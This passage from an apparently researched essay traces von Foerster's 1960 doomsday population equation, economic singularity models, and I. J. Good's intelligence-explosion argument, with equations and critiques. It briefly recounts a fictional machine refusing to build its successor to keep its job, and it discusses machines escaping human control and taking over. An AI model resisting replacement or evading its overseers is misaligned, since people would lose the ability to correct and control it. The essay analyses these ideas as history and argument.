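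Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the later papers in the dispute. Von Foerster and his co-authors replied to critics in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what follows from assumed birth and death rates, whereas a forecast states what will happen. In 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby reported there that world population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1990 he described the dispute as a scientific revolution in demography.

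Umpleby was right that world population was ahead of the formula in 1987, but he should have compared growth rates instead. The formula's annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left until 13 November 2026, which gives 1.6 percent in 1965, 2.5 percent in 1987 and 14 percent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s, fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s and was about 1.8 percent by 1987. Population was still ahead in 1987 only because of the lead it had gained in the 1960s.

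World population stayed ahead of von Foerster's curve until the middle of the 1990s. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still puts it ahead at the halfway mark in 1994, while MacEachern dates the first faltering to about 1993. *Human Population* (2018), a set of university lecture slides, shows population following the curve until around 1999. The dates differ mostly because they depend on how large a gap counts as a departure from the curve.

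In 1958 the United Nations, using the demographers' method, projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was much closer to the actual population than the formula's 6.9 billion. Smith and Moore are therefore too generous in calling the formula the most accurate predictor of population for almost two generations.

World population could not have followed the curve all the way to 2026, whatever people did. The formula gives growth of more than 5 percent a year after 2007. A birth rate of 50 per thousand people a year, among the highest any country has recorded, would produce growth of only 5 percent even if nobody died.

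But population stopped following the curve well before that limit, because an assumption in the derivation no longer held. Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that productivity, births minus deaths, "reflects in a sense the living standard". For most of history this was reasonable, since better-fed people had more surviving children. In the twentieth century medicine and sanitation cut death rates quickly, which sped up growth further. Then, in one country after another, richer and healthier couples chose smaller families. More people and better technology still raised living standards, but higher living standards no longer raised population growth.

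*End of the world in 2026?*, a web tutorial on the model, instead attributes the equation's failure to its omission of finite resources. That would be a good explanation if famine had stopped the growth, but falling birth rates stopped it. Cohen's explanation, that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children, is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which ends by recommending that people have fewer children.

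The world has roughly met the target of the peoplo-stat without building one. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), MacEachern puts the global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. According to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), fertility has probably fallen below the level at which each generation replaces itself. The population is still growing because people live longer and so many of them are young.

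### How a population formula became a singularity

The 1960 paper became part of the singularity literature because economists found a mechanism, based on ideas, that produces the same curve. The paper does not discuss thinking machines or give an equation for technology.

The economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for hyperbolic population growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. He also adopted Malthus's assumption that extra output feeds extra people until income per head returns to subsistence. Population therefore grows in step with technology, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. This is von Foerster's equation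 with k = 1, derived without his assumption that people form a coalition against nature.

Kremer found that population growth rates had risen roughly in line with population over most of the past million years. As a natural experiment, he also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region had the most advanced technology and the densest population, and the others followed in order of size, as his model predicts. Four regions are a very small sample, however, and they differed in many ways besides size. Kremer's fuller model also allows for the population's departure from the hyperbolic curve, because it lets families have fewer children once they are rich enough.

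Others applied the mathematics to the economy. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population, economic output and stock indices with curves that have a finite-time singularity, and put the singularity at about 2052. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted gross world product over about 12,000 years. He added random shocks to growth at every step, so his model gives a spread of dates, with a median of 2047. Roodman took the result to mean that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could collapse as well as explode. He did not expect output to become infinite.

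The blogger Scott Alexander drew nearly the opposite lesson in a 2019 essay, *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. He observed that the world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for thousands of years and stopped shrinking around 1960. He attributed the earlier acceleration to a loop in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. He argued that industry broke this loop by turning output into machines instead of people, since a tractor can replace a farm worker's muscles but can't invent anything. He suggested that AI might close the loop again if money could buy artificial researchers, much as food once supported human ones.

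Alexander labelled the argument very speculative and credited most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He also attributed Kremer's mechanism, in which each person has some chance of making a discovery, to von Foerster. The 1960 paper instead relies on coalitions between people and on technology that somehow always proves adequate.

For the proposed loop to produce hyperbolic growth, the growth rate must keep rising as the economy gets bigger, and artificial researchers alone don't guarantee that. If the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the effect of extra researchers, growth is only exponential, or slower. Without AI, a shrinking population can make living standards stagnate, as the economist Charles Jones showed in 2022 using a model in which ideas come from people.

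### Can old population figures show a hyperbola?

All these arguments rely on estimates of how many people lived before anyone counted them. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), objected that the early figures are too poor to support them. Growth might have accelerated smoothly for ten thousand years, or it might equally have been exponential at one slow rate for most of that time and then jumped to a faster rate with the industrial revolution. The second history gives no reason to expect another acceleration from population size alone.

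The 1960 fit illustrates his point. The formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, and since the typical error was only 7 percent, the earliest figure used in the fit must have been fairly close to that. Modern estimates run from about 170 to 400 million. The formula also has population doubling between the years 1 and 1000, while one widely used set of United Nations figures has it rising only from 300 to 310 million. The small error is therefore weak evidence that the formula matches ancient populations.

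In the *Human Population* slides, exponential growth fits the data from 10,000 BC to 1700, and a hyperbola fits only from then on. A "hyperexponential" curve, whose growth rate itself rises exponentially, fits the later data about as well as the hyperbola does, but it is finite at every date.

One reply is that growth still accelerates if it is a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a series in 2000, with the economy doubling roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years in the industrial era. He thought another jump in the growth rate was possible. Another reply is that a hyperbola with random shocks, as in Roodman's model, can stay flat for centuries and then leap.

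Both replies are fair, and growth was certainly far faster in 1960 than in antiquity. But they support only the claim that growth accelerated, and the date depends on the exact curve. *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonably good fit to the data, including the years since 1960, with k at 1.17 and doomsday around 2100.

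## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the intelligence explosion

In Kremer's loop, people's inventions support more people. I. J. Good described a loop in which machines invent better machines. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, published the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

### The argument of 1965

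The argument takes up three sentences of a long paper that is mostly about memory and meaning. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
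5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps hold up well. If a machine designs better than any human, its best design beats any that humans could produce. Humans designed the machine, so it can design something better than itself.

But this yields only one better machine. It leaves open how much better the new machine would be, how long the work would take, and whether the new machine could do the same. Good's only answer to these questions was the word "unquestionably". The end of step 4 also adds less than it seems to, since any machine that meets the definition has already left human intelligence far behind.

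Good asked whether a machine that could design its successor would want to. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still add new equipment to itself, bit by bit, until it had improved "out of all recognition".

People who quote the three sentences seldom quote the rest of the paper, which begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good expected the first such machine to be a vast artificial neural network, made of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. Its teachers would reward and punish it much as they would a child, and it would learn what words mean without anyone first solving all the problems of semantics. This was a good guess about how AI would develop, though he also thought the artificial neurons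 might communicate by tiny radio transmitters.

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for the factor of two. Soon afterwards he raised the awkward case of whales, which by one estimate have about three times as many neurons as people, and wrote that some of them might be ultraintelligent.

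Good based his valuation of such a machine on an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million. At those values, even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would repay the investment. If the machine's value is negative, however, the same calculation is a reason not to build it at any price.

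### Earlier versions of the idea

Good cited three earlier works on the intelligence explosion, all his own: a 1951 book review, a lecture at IBM and a 1962 book chapter. The lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), already contains most of the argument. He gave it in December 1958 to discuss the perceptron, an early neural network designed by psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Near the end, he suggested that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design an even better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" will "clearly" occur, machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody will need to work.

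The documentary maker James Barrat interviewed Good's friends for a book on AI. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the book, dates the idea's origin to talks that Good gave in 1962. The IBM lecture shows that this is about four years too late.

The lecture also describes how a machine might improve itself. Good defined learning as changing a procedure in response to experience so that it tends to work better. A machine can also learn at a second level, by improving its method of making such changes, then at a third, and so on. If it could detect when it had found a better way to classify its experiences, it could reward itself and improve without a teacher. Good saw that the hard part was recognising the improvement. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about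 1972 and 1988. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century.

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had come close to the idea a few years before the lecture. His *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (1952) took up von Neumann's self-copying automaton and added that, since such a machine can learn, it could make other machines "better adapted to its environment". The machine itself would be the source of improvement, but McCulloch did not suggest that the better-adapted machines would be better at making the next ones. He applied the idea to the past, describing humans as robots descended from simpler robots. In 1959 Good cited other work by McCulloch, but not this paper.

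Neither of Good's texts cites the "singularity" remark. The lecture cites von Neumann only on getting reliable results from unreliable components. The 1965 paper has more than a hundred references, including one to a book that von Foerster co-edited, but none to the population paper. Good and von Neumann both wrote of a "critical size", but von Neumann's lecture containing that phrase was not published until 1966. Good may have heard some of von Neumann's ideas second-hand, but the written evidence suggests that he arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion independently of the other forerunners.

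### How fast is an explosion?

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, divides such claims into a quantity, its accelerated growth and a resulting break in human history. Good named the quantity and the break but gave no rate of growth. A simple equation shows how much depends on the rate:

dI/dt = c I^p

Here I is the intelligence of the best machine, c sets the initial pace, and p measures how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth. In the table, I starts at 1 and c is 0.1, so all three machines initially improve at 10 percent a year.

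| Year | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | – |
| 100 | 36 | 22,000 | – |

The formulas are (1 + 0.05t)² for p = ½, e^(0.1t) for p = 1 and 1/(1 − 0.1t) for p = 2. The last is von Foerster's population equation with k = 1. In all three cases machines keep designing better machines, which is all that Good's first three steps require. But with p = ½, progress slows to less than 2 percent a year by year 100, which few people would call an explosion.

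Any p above 1 gives a finite-time singularity, but it may be a long way off. With p = 1.1, it comes in year 100. After ten years, that machine would be less than 6 percent ahead of the exponential one, so early measurements would give very little evidence of whether a singularity lay ahead.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, supplied a calculation with a date. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that artificial computer scientists already exist and that people keep buying more of them. Let N be the size of the whole community of computer scientists, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

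dN/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = A N.

In the first equation, spending at a rate R buys new researchers at the going price. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of fixed size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give

dN/dt = A(N² − 1)/2 + R.

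Once N is large, the N² term dominates, so the equation behaves like the p = 2 column and N becomes infinite on a finite date. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that N would become infinite after 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so a budget one hundredth the size makes the wait less than five times as long. Solving the equation again gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so his figures are slightly too high.

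He also estimated that hardware with the power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring the total down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 would then lead to infinity in about 2036.

Solomonoff warned that when infinities like this occur in science, the equations have usually broken down. He expected only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But in his equation, N passes 10 about fourteen months before it becomes infinite and 100 only six weeks before, so even the hundredfold forecast depends on the equation holding almost until then.

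The second equation is the doubtful one. If each doubling of computing power per dollar takes twice as much research as the last, the equation becomes d(ln x)/dt = AN/x, or dx/dt = AN, and the singularity disappears. N and x both settle into exponential growth, doubling about every five years when R is 0.1.

Solomonoff's artificial scientists also need not be cleverer than human ones, because the explosion is in their number. In that respect his model is closer to von Foerster's than to Good's. In an afterthought, however, he suggested that one large machine would get far more done than the same computing power divided among separate scientists, because its parts could communicate much better.

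### The premise Good left out

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified an assumption that Good's argument depends on, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine in the series would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

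Chalmers thought opponents would do best to attack this premise. A 10 percent gain might allow only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Machines in such a series would keep designing better ones indefinitely, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

He replied that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and for long enough rather than all the way to infinity. This makes the premise much easier to accept, but whether any real kind of system satisfies it is an empirical question that Good's definition cannot settle.

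Chalmers also noted that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. For any scale on which it works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails, perhaps a logarithmic one, where the exponential column in the table would plot as a straight line. He therefore limited the argument to scales that fit our intuitions about intelligence. He also gave a version that replaces intelligence with any ability, such as programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of it.

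The thesis also includes no timescale. Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which each generation of machines also thinks twice as fast as the last. If the first generation takes two years to produce its successor and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. He expected physical limits to stop this, though possibly far above the human level.

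By late 2026, AI laboratories had begun to measure parts of the loop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously and that Claude models made the ratings.

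The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35 percent faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly qualified this in November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, and explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. So Good's loop has started, with people still in it, but nobody has shown that the gains are proportionate.

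### What Good thought would follow

Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequences. He argued that the machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

This objection to the "docile enough" condition is fair. Anyone who relies on a machine's advice about how to control it must already trust the machine, so the condition assumes part of what the advice is supposed to provide. But Vinge underrated how much Good had thought about the danger. In the 1959 lecture, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He expected a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many, so he favoured more work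 on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

The 1965 paper is calmer in tone, but Good still mentions the possibility "that the human race will become redundant". He also asks whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle one that has become obsolete. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association for dealing with the dangers.

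Vinge's quotation from Good also ends too early. It includes the forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century but breaks off mid-sentence. The next sentence in Good's paper is "This will transform society in an unimaginable way." That is close to Vinge's fourth claim, though Good did not develop it and may have meant only that the changes would be enormous. He did imagine some of them in a passage from the 1962 chapter that Barrat quotes, where he expected overpopulation because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment because they would design efficient low-grade robots.

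Good later changed his mind about whether ultraintelligent machines would help humanity survive. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiography in the third person for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and close friend for some thirty years, gave a copy to Barrat after Good's death. Good recalls the first sentence of the 1965 paper and says that he now suspects "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He had concluded that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and added, "He thinks we are lemmings." Vinge had given much the same reason in 1993, when he argued that the advantages of automation are so compelling that anyone who forbids it merely lets someone else get it first.
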